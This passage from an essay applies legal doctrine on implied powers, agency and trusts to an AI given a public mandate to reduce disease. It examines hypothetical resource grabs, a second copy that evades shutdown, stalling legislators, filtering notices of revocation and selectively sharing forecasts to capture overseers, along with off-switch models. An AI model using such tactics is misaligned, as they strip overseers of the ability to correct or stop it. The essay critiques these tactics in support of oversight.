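The word "reasonable" is useful only if agents and principals share a good deal of common sense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain how much human agreements depend on it. Someone who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has probably not discussed what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts are nearly always incomplete because people can't foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. The reward function that represents an AI's goal is nearly always incomplete for the same reasons.

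The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, but now there is a vase in its path. Knocking over the vase doesn't reduce the reward, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract paid only for moving boxes would walk around the vase. She knows people would blame her for breaking it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel bad. These unwritten penalties are part of her contract, but the robot's reward function lacks them.

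A rule against breaking things would not solve the problem, because the right answer depends on the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold equipment urgently needed by trauma patients, so nobody cares about the vase. They then imagine that the vase is sacred and that the patients believe breaking it would make them less likely to recover. The trauma case is awkward for the disease mandate because people are always dying of some disease. A system that considered only its goal could therefore treat every day as an emergency and every obstacle as something it may break.

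Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. Today's language models are much better at predicting condemnation than the robot in the example. A model could probably predict that people would object if it bought most of the country's laboratories. Getting it to give that prediction enough weight is a separate problem, and experiments have to measure how well AI agents stay within the scope of their tasks.

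Some situations are also too new to have settled norms. Agency law relies on the customs of a trade, and no such trade exists for running AI systems that could buy up an industry. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave a gap in a contract on purpose, expecting a court to fill it later with better information. The ministry could do the same for large purchases, but it would have to require the system to ask before making them.

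## Acquiring resources and powers too great to be implied

If nobody has told the disease system to ask before making large purchases, a court may have to decide which purchases the vote implicitly authorized. The rules for private agents work well for small purchases. For large ones, constitutional law adds that a power can be a useful means to an authorized end and still be too important to infer, so the holder of a mandate has it only if someone granted it by name. Acquiring resources is a good test of this idea because money and property help with almost every task, and several of the leading cases are about one or the other.

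### A bank but not a tax

*McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) took up the question that had divided Washington's cabinet. Congress had chartered a second national bank, Maryland had taxed it, and the cashier of the bank's Baltimore branch refused to pay. Chief Justice John Marshall upheld the bank and, like Hamilton, read "necessary" generously. But he also limited which powers could be implied. He said that Congress could create a corporation as a means because doing so is not "a great substantive and independent power". Powers that do fit that description, such as making war, levying taxes and regulating commerce, could not, he said, be implied as incidental to other powers.

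*Rethinking the Federal Eminent Domain Power* (Baude, 2013) traces this distinction to the debate over the first bank. Madison was confident that requiring an end authorizes the means to it, but he told the House of Representatives to consider both how important an unlisted power was and how closely it was connected to a listed one. He reasoned that the more important a power was, the less likely the drafters were to have left it to be inferred. Hamilton, who defended the bank, accepted this principle but replied that his opponents had exaggerated the importance of creating a corporation.

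Taxation shows why acquiring resources should count as a power too great to be implied. A government needs money to pay soldiers, run courts and deliver mail. If Congress had every power that was useful for its other tasks, it could have taxed people without any clause about taxes, yet taxation comes first on the Constitution's list of its powers. Baude points out that weak taxing powers had been a major defect of the previous constitution, the Articles of Confederation. If the new one had not mentioned taxes, few people would have assumed that it fixed this defect by implication.

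Governments use taxation to acquire resources for almost any goal, so it is the closest constitutional parallel to a convergent subgoal. The drafters debated the power to tax and wrote it down, rather than treating it as implied by its usefulness. The Constitution's list of powers is an imperfect guide to which powers are great, though, because it also includes minor ones such as establishing post roads, and Madison admitted that the drafters had not been systematic. Marshall gave examples of great powers but no test for recognizing them.

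### How the federal government came to take land

Eminent domain is a government's power to take property, usually land, without the owner's consent. It is very useful for building roads, since one owner who refuses to sell can block a route. The Constitution does not list this power, and Baude argues that for about seventy-five years most people thought the federal government did not have it inside the states, because it was too great to infer. He compares it to taxation, which also takes property from people who have not individually agreed. In Britain, the king could neither tax nor take property this way unless Parliament explicitly allowed it.

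The federal government still managed to build things. When it wanted lighthouses on Baker's Island and Cape Cod, Massachusetts passed a law in 1796 that let a federal agent apply to a state court. Three impartial landowners would then set the price the United States would pay. Before work began on the Cumberland Road, which ran west from Maryland, Congress told President Jefferson to get the consent of the states along the route. Pennsylvania and Virginia consented and let the builders lay the road across private land under state law. Buying from a willing owner was much less of a problem. In 1790, Congress bought the site of the West Point fort without waiting for the state's approval.

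A government may leave a power unused for many reasons, so this practice alone would be weak evidence that the power did not exist. Baude's stronger evidence is that people explicitly denied that the power existed. In *Pollard's Lessee v. Hagan* (1845), for example, the Supreme Court said that the United States had "no constitutional capacity" to exercise eminent domain outside the capital district and the territories. Some prominent figures, including the politician Henry Clay and the judge Joseph Story, disagreed but did not persuade the majorities of their day.

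This changed around the Civil War. Congress authorized a taking at Rock Island, Illinois, in 1864, and the Supreme Court approved the federal power of eminent domain in *Kohl v. United States* (1875). The Court reasoned that the power to establish post offices and courts included authority to obtain sites for them by familiar means, such as eminent domain. It also drew on two newly prominent theories: that a national government has some powers simply because it is sovereign, and that it should not have to depend on the states. By the late 1970s, the federal government was starting 7,000 to 8,000 condemnations a year.

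This change happened without a constitutional amendment. A power that one generation thought too great to be implied became an ordinary tool for the next, and Baude says many people can no longer imagine it was ever controversial. A public that relied on the same kind of unwritten limit to restrain its disease system could lose that limit in the same way.

### The power to regulate imports

The most important recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 statute allows the president, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and responded with tariffs, including 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. The tariffs on most Chinese goods totaled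 145% at one point. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the statute did not authorize tariffs.

The government had argued that tariffs are a well-known way of regulating trade. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, agreed that taxes can serve regulatory ends. He said the question was instead whether Congress, when it gave the president the power to regulate imports, also gave him the power to impose tariffs at his sole discretion. In the case of the disease ballot, likewise, buying laboratories can be a means of reducing disease without being a power that the vote conferred.

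All six justices in the majority relied on the wording of the statute. It lists nine verbs, including "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties. Many federal statutes let officials regulate something, but the government could not find one in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, may regulate trading in securities but may not tax it. The statute in this case also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading it to authorize taxes would have made it partly unconstitutional. Justice Elena Kagan added that the nine verbs and the eleven kinds of transaction they govern make 99 possible actions, and that, apart from the disputed one, none of them raises revenue.

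Roberts also wrote a part that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that this part is not binding precedent. It applies the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorization from Congress before exercising a power of vast economic and political significance. Roberts observed that the government expected the tariffs to reduce the deficit by $4 trillion. No president had used the statute for tariffs in almost half a century. When Congress did delegate tariff power, it did so explicitly and set limits, such as a maximum of 15% for 150 days. Kagan and two other justices thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. Six justices therefore agreed that the grant did not include this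 useful means, but only three said that its importance required clearer words.

Everyone in the case accepted that the statute let the president limit imports or ban them altogether. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent that two other justices joined, argued that it made little sense to let a president block all goods from China but not charge even a $1 tariff on them. He added that in 1976 the Supreme Court had unanimously let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust" imports. The majority answered that the 1976 case involved a more sweeping statute that mentioned duties, and that tariffs differ in kind from bans because they raise money for the Treasury.

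The point about money matters for an AI because an act that is milder for the person affected can still give the AI more power. Suppose the disease system may close any laboratory that leaks dangerous germs. Could it instead let a leaky laboratory stay open in exchange for a tenth of its income? The owner might well prefer that. But closing the laboratory would bring the system no money, while the fee would give it funds for its next purchase and a reason to look for more leaks. Kavanaugh's argument has some force here too, because a system that could only close laboratories might close some that it could have handled more gently.

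### Rights that general words do not override

British courts have a related rule, the principle of legality, which protects individual rights. Its best-known statement comes from *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Simms* (1999). Two prisoners serving life sentences for murder said they were innocent and wanted journalists to investigate. The prison authorities, who had broad powers over visits, refused interviews unless the journalists promised not to publish what they heard. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that this blanket policy was unlawful.

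Courts presume that even very general words in a statute leave fundamental rights intact, unless the statute overrides them expressly or by necessary implication. Lord Hoffmann explained that the full implications of general or ambiguous words "may have passed unnoticed in the democratic process". Parliament can still override a right, but it must "squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost".

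This rule covers less than the idea of great powers. It would apply if the disease system seized a laboratory or opened private medical records, but not if it bought a laboratory from a willing seller, since that overrides nobody's rights. The words "as far as possible" would not authorize the seizure or the access to records, because they are the kind of general language the rule is about.

### Intention or imposed value

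Lord Hoffmann's explanation can be read as a claim about what legislators probably meant, or as a polite way for judges to protect something they value. Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed in much the same way about the major questions doctrine in the tariff case.

Barrett thinks the doctrine helps to find a statute's most natural meaning. In an earlier case she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought most people would say the trip went beyond the instruction, even though the children had fun. A reasonable reader considers who is speaking, to whom and in what setting. For a statute, that setting includes a constitution that gives lawmaking to Congress, so the reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself.

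Gorsuch replies that rollercoasters plainly are fun, so the words alone cannot rule out the trip. He thinks the example works only because we already believe that people acting for others need clear permission to do something extraordinary. If one parent had given the other the same instruction, the trip might have been fine. He adds that the Court has refused to apply broad words to things those words fairly clearly described. For instance, it held that a regulator with authority over "drugs" could not regulate tobacco, although the statute's definition of a drug seemed to cover nicotine. Gorsuch readily calls this a rule that protects the Constitution's division of powers. Barrett objects that judges have no clear authority to give a statute a less natural meaning to protect a value. Kagan has complained that the doctrine did this in earlier cases.

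Gorsuch seems right that ordinary meaning doesn't explain every case, and Barrett's question about where judges get this authority is still a good one. The dispute also has practical consequences for a mandate, because if the presumption reflects what voters intended, evidence of their intentions could defeat it. Suppose every household had received a leaflet saying the system would buy most of the country's laboratories, and surveys showed people had read it and approved. Barrett's approach might then allow the purchases, while Gorsuch's would still require words on the ballot authorizing them.

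Both approaches lead to the same result for the actual disease ballot. Many voters believe that AI systems do only what people tell them, so a one-sentence ballot measure could easily have implications that nobody noticed. The risk is probably greater than in a parliament, where committees and lawyers examine a bill line by line. The public could also answer Barrett's question by adopting the presumption before the vote, so that judges would be following a rule the public had chosen.

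### A test for acquisitions

These cases suggest four considerations for deciding whether a mandate implies an acquisition it does not mention.

Scale is the most obvious sign that a power is too great to be implied. Marshall spoke of "great" powers, and Roberts compared the tariffs with the $430 billion of student debt at stake in an earlier case. For an AI system, the best comparison is usually with the budget that came with the task.

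Marshall also called these powers "independent". One way to judge whether an acquisition is independent of the task is to ask whether it would be just as useful for a different goal. A billion dollars in cash would help a railway builder, but a freezer full of tumor samples would not. By this test, being useful for many different goals, which is what makes a subgoal convergent, counts against implied authority. The test isn't sufficient on its own, because an ordinary computer is also useful for almost everything.

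A third consideration is the effect on the rights of people who have not agreed. Taxation, eminent domain and the prison policy in *Simms* all affected people's rights without their individual consent. A purchase from a willing seller normally does not, though it may still harm others if it leaves them with no alternative.

The last is reversibility. Gorsuch notes that a private person can withdraw an agent's authority, but Congress may find a power almost impossible to get back because the president can veto the bill that would reclaim it. Late correction can also be expensive, as the tariffs showed. Lower courts had ruled against them but put their rulings on hold, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the final decision. Kavanaugh warned that the government might have to refund billions of dollars to importers, some of whom might already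 have passed the cost on to their customers.

In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), an English case about officials who had seized a writer's papers, Lord Camden said that a power claimed by the executive ought to be "as clear as it is extensive". The same principle would work for an AI. The larger, more independent, more intrusive and harder to reverse an acquisition is, the clearer the authorization should be. These considerations don't need to be added up into a score.

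How broadly the system describes the power it is using also matters. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the president's claim that he could tax any product from any country at any rate for any length of time, not whether a 10% tariff was reasonable. If the disease system justifies buying one laboratory by claiming that it may buy anything that reduces disease, it is claiming a power that covers far more than that laboratory. The same purchase is easy to defend if the system claims only that it may spend its research budget on places to do research.

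Suppose the country has 200 private laboratories and the ministry renews the system's $50 million budget every year. The table compares three acquisitions.

| | One laboratory | 30 laboratories | 150 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and source of money | $4 million from the budget | $400 million borrowed on the public's credit | $2 billion from drug sales and laboratory fees |
| Scale | 8% of one year's budget | Eight years' budget | Three quarters of the private laboratories |
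| Independence from the task | Low, because a current cancer trial needs it | High, because borrowed money could pay for anything | Very high, because the fees give the system its own income |
| Effect on others | Little, with a willing seller | Taxpayers owe the debt | Researchers and hospitals have few alternatives |
| Reversibility | The system can resell it within months | The debt may outlast the laboratories | Very hard after mergers and closures |
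| Does the vote imply it? | Yes | No, without strong evidence | No |

Buying one laboratory is routine. Buying thirty is a harder case, because each might be worth having and every seller might be willing. The problem is the loan. Gorsuch cites *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), in which an English court held that a mine's manager could not borrow on the owners' credit without express authority, even in a sudden emergency. The budget is another reason not to infer a power to borrow. Kagan argued that if "regulate" included tariffs, presidents could escape all the careful limits in other tariff laws. Similarly, if the disease mandate included a power to borrow, the system could exceed its annual limit of $50 million whenever it found a lender. Barrett and Gorsuch would be most likely to disagree about this case. If the legislature had published a plan for a national network of thirty laboratories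 just before the vote, Barrett might accept the plan as a sufficient clue, but Gorsuch would probably still want the power to borrow stated in plain words.

With 150 laboratories, the system would have something close to a power to tax. Other researchers would have to pay its fees, and it could keep buying without asking the ministry for money. A legislature that funds a system every year can control it by refusing to pay. Even Kavanaugh relied on this kind of check when he argued that Congress could restrain the tariffs through its annual spending bills. An acquisition that frees the system from needing this funding removes the check, so the public should have to approve it explicitly.

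### Doctrines from another setting

A skeptic could object that the American cases protect a particular constitution. They keep the president from taking over the work of Congress, or the federal government from taking over the work of the states. No founding document divides power between an AI system with a mandate and anyone else.

But courts demanded clear words for extraordinary powers before the Constitution existed, and they have also done so where no such division is at stake. Gorsuch describes a 1786 case in which the Company of Cutlers, which regulated English knife makers, seized some forks it considered badly made. The court held that the company could not do this because Parliament had not expressly given it a power of forfeiture. In 1857, an Alabama court considered a town that could license liquor sellers and charged $1,000 for a license. The court thought this amounted to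 a ban, which the town's charter did not expressly allow. Barrett denies that such cases let judges override a statute's natural meaning, but she accepts that they show a background convention about how to read grants of power, and the test for AI mandates needs only such a convention.

In one respect, the case for the presumption is stronger for an AI than for a president. Gorsuch concedes that the presumption may carry less weight where the president has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. The disease system's authority to act for the public comes entirely from its mandate.

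### When the public wants the job done

The more troubling objection is that these doctrines can stop a mandate from working. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the Supreme Court blocked a vaccine requirement covering 84 million people and a nationwide halt to evictions that health officials had ordered to slow the spread of infection. The dissenting justices thought the statutes' broad wording covered both measures. Kagan has argued that legislators often delegate broadly on purpose, because they know they lack expertise and cannot predict how circumstances will change. Voters may have chosen the words "as far as possible" for the same reasons.

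Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If the legislature takes six months to approve a group of laboratories, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. A test that counts only the irreversible effects of acting would leave out those deaths.

How much this matters depends largely on how quickly someone can answer a request for more power. In *Ahmed v. HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court quashed orders that froze the assets of suspected terrorists. The Treasury had relied on a statute that let it do whatever was "necessary or expedient" to carry out decisions of the United Nations Security Council, but the court held that such general words did not authorize such a severe interference with people's rights. About two weeks later, Parliament passed a temporary law restoring the orders. In the early United States, the lighthouses were also built even though the federal government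 had to ask the states for help with the land.

A divided legislature might take years instead of weeks. The public could prepare by granting a limited emergency power in advance, much as Congress allowed temporary tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days. For example, the disease system could lease extra laboratories during an epidemic, up to a fixed sum, while the legislature considered a larger request. Some emergencies would exceed any limit the public set, and people would be worse off as a result.

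That is a real loss, but reading the mandate too broadly is usually harder to correct than reading it too narrowly. If the public decides that its reading was too narrow, it can grant the system more laboratories, though it cannot recover the lost time. Taking 150 laboratories away would be harder, because the system would already run most of the country's medical research and have good reason to keep them.

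## Self-preservation and resistance to correction

If the disease system buys a laboratory it had no right to buy, the ministry can order it to sell. An act that makes the ministry's orders ineffective is harder to correct, because the ministry relies on those orders to correct the system. The second copy and the delay are both acts of this kind. Still, a system has to keep running to do any work, so not everything it does to preserve itself can count as resistance.

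### Upkeep, copies, delay and persuasion

A research system that lost its data in every power cut would be of little use, so a reasonable agent would make backups, replace failing disks and keep intruders out. These precautions need no separate approval. They guard against accidents and thieves without protecting the system from its own operators. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) draw a similar distinction in *The Off-Switch Game* between lightning disabling a robot and a person switching it off. The person probably has a reason, so reaching for the switch gives the robot information about what people want, which a lightning strike does not.

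One way to tell upkeep from resistance is to ask whether the act would make a complete stop less likely to work if the ministry ordered one. A backup that the ministry knows about and can switch off passes this test. The second copy fails it, because the system made it to keep running after the engineers had switched off the first. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls this kind of move "bypass". The switch still works on the machine it controls, but it no longer stops the system. Telling the ministry about the copy would not help much if the ministry still could not switch it off.

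Upkeep should also cover the off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the requirements that Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a "corrigible" AI, meaning one that accepts correction. Such an AI should tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break. By this standard, a system that replaced every worn disk but neglected a broken off switch would be resisting correction.

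Delay is harder to classify. Suppose the engineers order a shutdown while the system controls drug pumps for forty trial patients. Taking ten minutes to hand the pumps over to nurses is part of shutting down safely, and the engineers would surely want it, but taking three years to finish the trial is resistance. For delays in between, it matters most who sets the length. The engineers keep that decision if the system asks for another hour and obeys the answer, but not if it takes the hour without asking. The ministry could avoid most disputes by writing a handover time into the shutdown procedure. Delaying the legislature can't be justified as a safe handover, because the delay would last as long as the system preferred its old goal.

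An AI can warn the legislature that a narrower goal will lead to deaths without resisting correction, and keeping quiet might be a failure of duty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a proposal by Carey and Everitt that an AI should keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when one would be beneficial. But a system can also use information to influence whether people intervene. Clark separates people's ability to override an AI from how likely they are to do it, and notes that honest and dishonest systems may both reduce that likelihood. A system has earned its overseers' trust if they decide to leave it alone while they can still stop it and see accurately what it does, but it has captured them if they leave it alone because it has degraded their information, their options or their ability to coordinate.

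Persuasion becomes capture when the system gains by controlling what overseers see separately from what it does. Suppose it forecasts between 200 and 900 extra cancer deaths a year under the new goal. A memo with the whole range, the method and the likely gains against infection would be honest persuasion. Sending only the figure of 900, and only to legislators with sick relatives, would be capture, even though the forecast was real. Clark concedes that this distinction becomes less useful as AI systems become more capable, because overseers who can't evaluate a system's conduct can't give it informed trust, however honest it is. The legislature would therefore need forecasts from someone other than the system.

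### A decision the public can still change

Resisting correction seems to differ in kind from buying too many laboratories. The system may act for the public only because the public decided that it should, and the public can change that decision. When the system blocks a change, it relies on the old decision while preventing the public or its representatives from making a new one. It can't infer permission to do this from the old decision, because it is preventing them from settling whether that decision still stands.

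The classic version of this argument is in John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Section 149 says that all power given in trust for an end is "limited by that end". If the holder manifestly neglects or opposes the end, the power returns to the people who gave it, and they may place it elsewhere. Locke thus uses the end to limit the holder's power, whereas Hobbes had used it to justify a right to the means. Locke adds that whoever appoints a deputy must be the judge of whether he has kept the trust, and must "have still a Power to discard him".

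Two of Locke's examples resemble the disease system's conduct. In section 155, an executive uses force to keep the legislature from meeting. Locke says this puts him in a state of war with the people, who have a right to restore their legislature. In section 222, a ruler uses money and offices to corrupt the people's representatives, or gets electors to choose candidates who have promised how they will vote. Locke calls this a great breach of trust because people choose representatives to hear the debate and weigh the reasons freely. He would probably have said the same about a system that sent half a forecast to six carefully chosen legislators.

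However, Locke doesn't let people dismiss a faithful government whenever they like. They regain power only if the holder breaks the trust or a fixed term runs out. In section 243, he says that a people who have set up a permanent legislature cannot take back their power while that government lasts. Someone could therefore argue that the disease system has reduced disease superbly and broken no trust, so Locke gives nobody grounds to change its goal. This would be a decent defense if the system were a government. But it is a deputy under an existing government, and by hindering the legislature it commits the kind of breach Locke describes in section 155.

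Agency law gives the principal a simpler right, to end an agent's authority without showing misconduct. According to the American Law Institute, the authority ends when the principal revokes it and the agent has notice, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. A principal who breaks a promise to keep an agent for five years may owe compensation, but the agent still loses the authority. Agents must also follow the principal's lawful instructions while they serve, so the ministry could narrow the system's work without dismissing it. Because revocation takes effect only once the agent has notice, the system would have a reason to avoid learning of it, for instance by filtering its mail, and the ministry would need to rule that out.

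There are exceptions. A borrower can give a lender the power to sell her car if she stops paying, and she can't cancel that power while she owes the money. But the lender holds it to protect his own interest, not as her agent. This exception applies only if the power's creator granted it to secure a duty or title, and the ballot did nothing like that. The disease system therefore couldn't use the exception by claiming to hold its powers for the benefit of the sick, who would lose if the public revoked them. An agent's authority can also outlast the principal's loss of mental capacity, but only if a written document provides for it.

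### Hobbes against deposing the sovereign

In *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, Hobbes argues that subjects who have authorized a sovereign can't lawfully revoke that authority and depose him. They agreed with one another to treat whatever he does as their own act, so by removing him they would break their word and take power that is now his. He made no agreement with them, so he can't forfeit his power by breaking one. And if some subjects accused him of a breach and others denied it, no judge could settle the dispute, and they would return to fighting.

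The point about judges is serious, because a right to remove a ruler for breaking a trust invites people to disagree about whether he has broken it, and Hobbes had seen that such disagreements could lead to civil war. A later chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of the Office of the Soveraign Representative*, says that people trusted the sovereign with power for the sake of their safety, but Hobbes doesn't let them enforce that trust.

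An AI system would have trouble using these arguments. The public already has a legislature and courts that can settle disputes about the mandate, so changing the system's goal doesn't return anyone to war. Hobbes also held that, where a sovereign already exists, anyone else who represents the people can do so only for particular ends that the sovereign limits. The disease system would be a representative of this lesser sort. To escape those limits, it would have to claim that the vote had implicitly made it sovereign. But Hobbes says that a grant of one of the sovereign's essential rights is void, whatever its words seem to give away, unless the sovereign renounces sovereignty itself "in direct termes".

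### Publics that tie their own hands

People sometimes want others to resist their later orders. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Some patients with bipolar disorder similarly ask their doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse treatment at the time, an arrangement known as a Ulysses contract. If such arrangements are legitimate, an agent can sometimes respect a person's authority by disobeying her.

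But Ulysses told the sailors to ignore his orders to untie him during a short stretch of sea where he expected his judgment to fail, and they untied him afterwards. They didn't infer this permission from his general wish to get home alive. A Ulysses contract likewise describes the episode and the treatment. We would call it abuse if a doctor inferred from a patient's wish for good health that he could ignore her refusals whenever he thought them unwise.

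Independent central banks are a better example of a public body with a goal. A government facing an election may want lower interest rates now and worry about inflation later, so legislatures give a bank the task of keeping prices stable and bar ministers from setting its rates. A bank that refuses a minister's demand is doing its job. But the law grants that independence explicitly, and the legislature can usually change the law. In Britain, the Treasury can give the Bank of England directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances. The European Central Bank has stronger protection, since changing the treaties behind it requires every member state to agree, but it still has no right to obstruct governments negotiating a new treaty.

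Entrenched clauses limit later correction the most, because they put part of a constitution beyond ordinary amendment. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would affect its principles of human dignity and democracy. The United States Constitution barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. Both clauses are explicit, and the American one shows that a public can bind itself to something terrible in clear words.

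These examples show that a public can ratify some resistance. A ballot could say that the disease system must keep its old goal for sixty days after the legislature adopts a new one, so that a sudden panic doesn't wreck a long trial. During those sixty days, the system would be following the public's instructions. The clause would have to mention the waiting period explicitly, because the power to delay a later decision is greater and harder to reverse than the power to make the purchases for which courts would already demand clear wording. It should also put someone other than the system in charge of timing the sixty days.

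Permanent resistance to correction is harder to justify by a vote. Suppose voters explicitly approved a rule that nobody may ever change the system's goal. Thirty years later, many of those voters would be dead, and most of the people living under the system might want something else. Locke thought that no society could hand over its own preservation to another's absolute will, because nobody has such a power to give. The difficulty remains even if one rejects his theory of natural law. Once the living public has withdrawn its support and has no way to act on that, the system may still be carrying out the old vote, but it is ruling the new public rather than acting as its agent.

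### An implied limit on the power to amend

If clear words can't authorize everything, even a broad grant of power must have limits. India's Supreme Court reached that conclusion about Article 368, which lets Parliament amend the constitution. In 1967 the court held that Parliament couldn't use this procedure to take away fundamental rights. Six years later, in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, the government's side claimed that Parliament could amend the constitution in any way short of repealing it, even to replace democracy with one-party rule.

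A bench of thirteen judges rejected that claim by seven votes to six. The majority held that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution, including the fundamental rights, but could not destroy its "basic structure". Article 368 doesn't contain that phrase, and the judges inferred the limit from what amending means, since a constitution that has lost its essential features is no longer the same constitution. In 1976 Parliament passed an amendment declaring that its amending power had no limits. The court struck this down in 1980, reasoning that a body with a limited power can't use that power to make it unlimited.

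This reasoning applies well to the disease system, whose mandate is limited partly because people can revise it. If the system uses its powers under the mandate to prevent revision, it makes a limited grant permanent without asking anyone. The doctrine also shows that courts can enforce unwritten limits.

However, the system could cite the same doctrine against the legislature. It might argue that curing cancer belongs to the basic structure of its mandate, so limiting the goal to infectious disease would destroy the mandate instead of amending it. Critics of the Indian doctrine similarly complain that unelected judges use it to overrule elected representatives. But the Indian court was protecting, among other things, people's ability to choose differently later, and its ruling did not make the judges' terms permanent. An AI that declared its own goal unamendable would be removing people's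 choice to change it, and would be deciding its own case.

### When an AI gains by letting people stop it

An AI might accept correction because doing so serves its own goal, even without a theory of authority. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims only to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good or bad a particular action would be for her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to stop it. If she would stop it exactly when the action is bad for her, the robot never does worse by letting her decide, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

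Suppose the disease system is considering a mass screening program that would be worth either +10 or −10 to the public. For simplicity, assume that people who misjudge the program are equally likely to stop a good one or allow a bad one.

| System's estimate that the program is good | Act at once | Wait, if people never misjudge | Wait, if people misjudge 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
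| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 70% confidence, the system gains a lot by waiting, because people will probably stop the program if it is bad. At 99%, it gains almost nothing, so even a small chance of human error makes acting at once look better. In this example, waiting is better only when the system's chance of being wrong is greater than the people's chance of misjudging. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the system still tends to gain less from waiting as its confidence rises. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is much better than the toddler at judging what it should do, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

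Designers can't solve this by making the system as unsure as possible, since a system with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that in their model, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If it could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants and decide for itself. A disease system with access to opinion surveys would have that option. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later extension by Garber and colleagues, in which private information can lead even an AI that shares people's aims to resist shutdown. This is a realistic worry for a disease system that knows far more medicine than its ministry.

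The result also assumes that the AI is already trying to do what people want, and *Corrigibility Transformation* calls getting an AI to do this a difficult open problem. The goal on the disease ballot is simply to reduce disease. An AI with that goal has no doubt about its goal, so it treats the legislature's new draft as an obstacle. If its goal were to reduce disease in the way the public wants, the draft would be evidence about that goal.

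*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of specified utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of the game. *The Oversight Game* describes the scheme as lexicographic, which means that a lower-ranked aim never outweighs a higher-ranked one. If accepting a stop ranked above reducing disease, the system would have no reason to prevent a stop, however likely one became. The fixed penalty in the earlier numerical example could not guarantee this result.

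The off-switch game is useful to engineers, but it doesn't establish who has the right to decide. An AI's incentive to defer shrinks as it grows more confident. The public's right to correct it doesn't depend on that confidence, just as a surgeon who is 99% sure that a patient is making a mistake still needs her consent.

### Does resistance follow from convergence?

If instrumental convergence made resistance inevitable, a right to correct an AI would be of little practical use. Thorstad argues that convergence leads to resistance only with several more assumptions, partly because an agent's other values may count against preserving itself, just as they may count against robbing a bank. He focuses mainly on whether agents would resist shutdown when their acts would cause an existential catastrophe, which would itself defeat many goals.

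He also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley imagines an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under his assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button.

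Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when someone asks, either because the request is evidence of danger or because the AI cares about people's wishes. He also rejects a result by Krakovna and Kramar because it treats every goal that fits an AI's training as equally likely to guide it in new situations. He distrusts counting reward functions for much the same reason.

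Thorstad adds that guarding against shutdown resistance can make an AI less useful. One proposal is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a small game where an agent could collect more coins by running longer, such an agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. A medical system built this way might neglect the upkeep it needs to finish a trial.

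Clark is more worried, but he explicitly limits his argument to agents that are settled on a goal and see no value in being corrected, even as a way to catch their own mistakes. For such an agent, the chance of being overridden is purely a disadvantage. Clark grants that researchers dispute how common these agents are, and that we can't infer from this disadvantage what an agent will do about it. He and Thorstad therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both arguments depend heavily on how an AI regards a request to stop. Experiments on shutdown only partly show how an AI regards such a request.

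Clark's most original point is that an AI whose goal is human flourishing has no reason to destroy people but may still have a reason to manipulate the few who can override it. Suppose 500 officials and engineers oversee a system for a country of 50 million, and its goal adds up everyone's welfare equally. Even if manipulation destroyed all of an overseer's welfare, manipulating all 500 would reduce the total by only about one part in 100,000. The system would have a reason to do it if it predicted that escaping correction would raise the total by more than that. The result changes if living under manipulated overseers counts as a harm to all 50 million, or if the system is forbidden to manipulate anyone, whatever the benefit.

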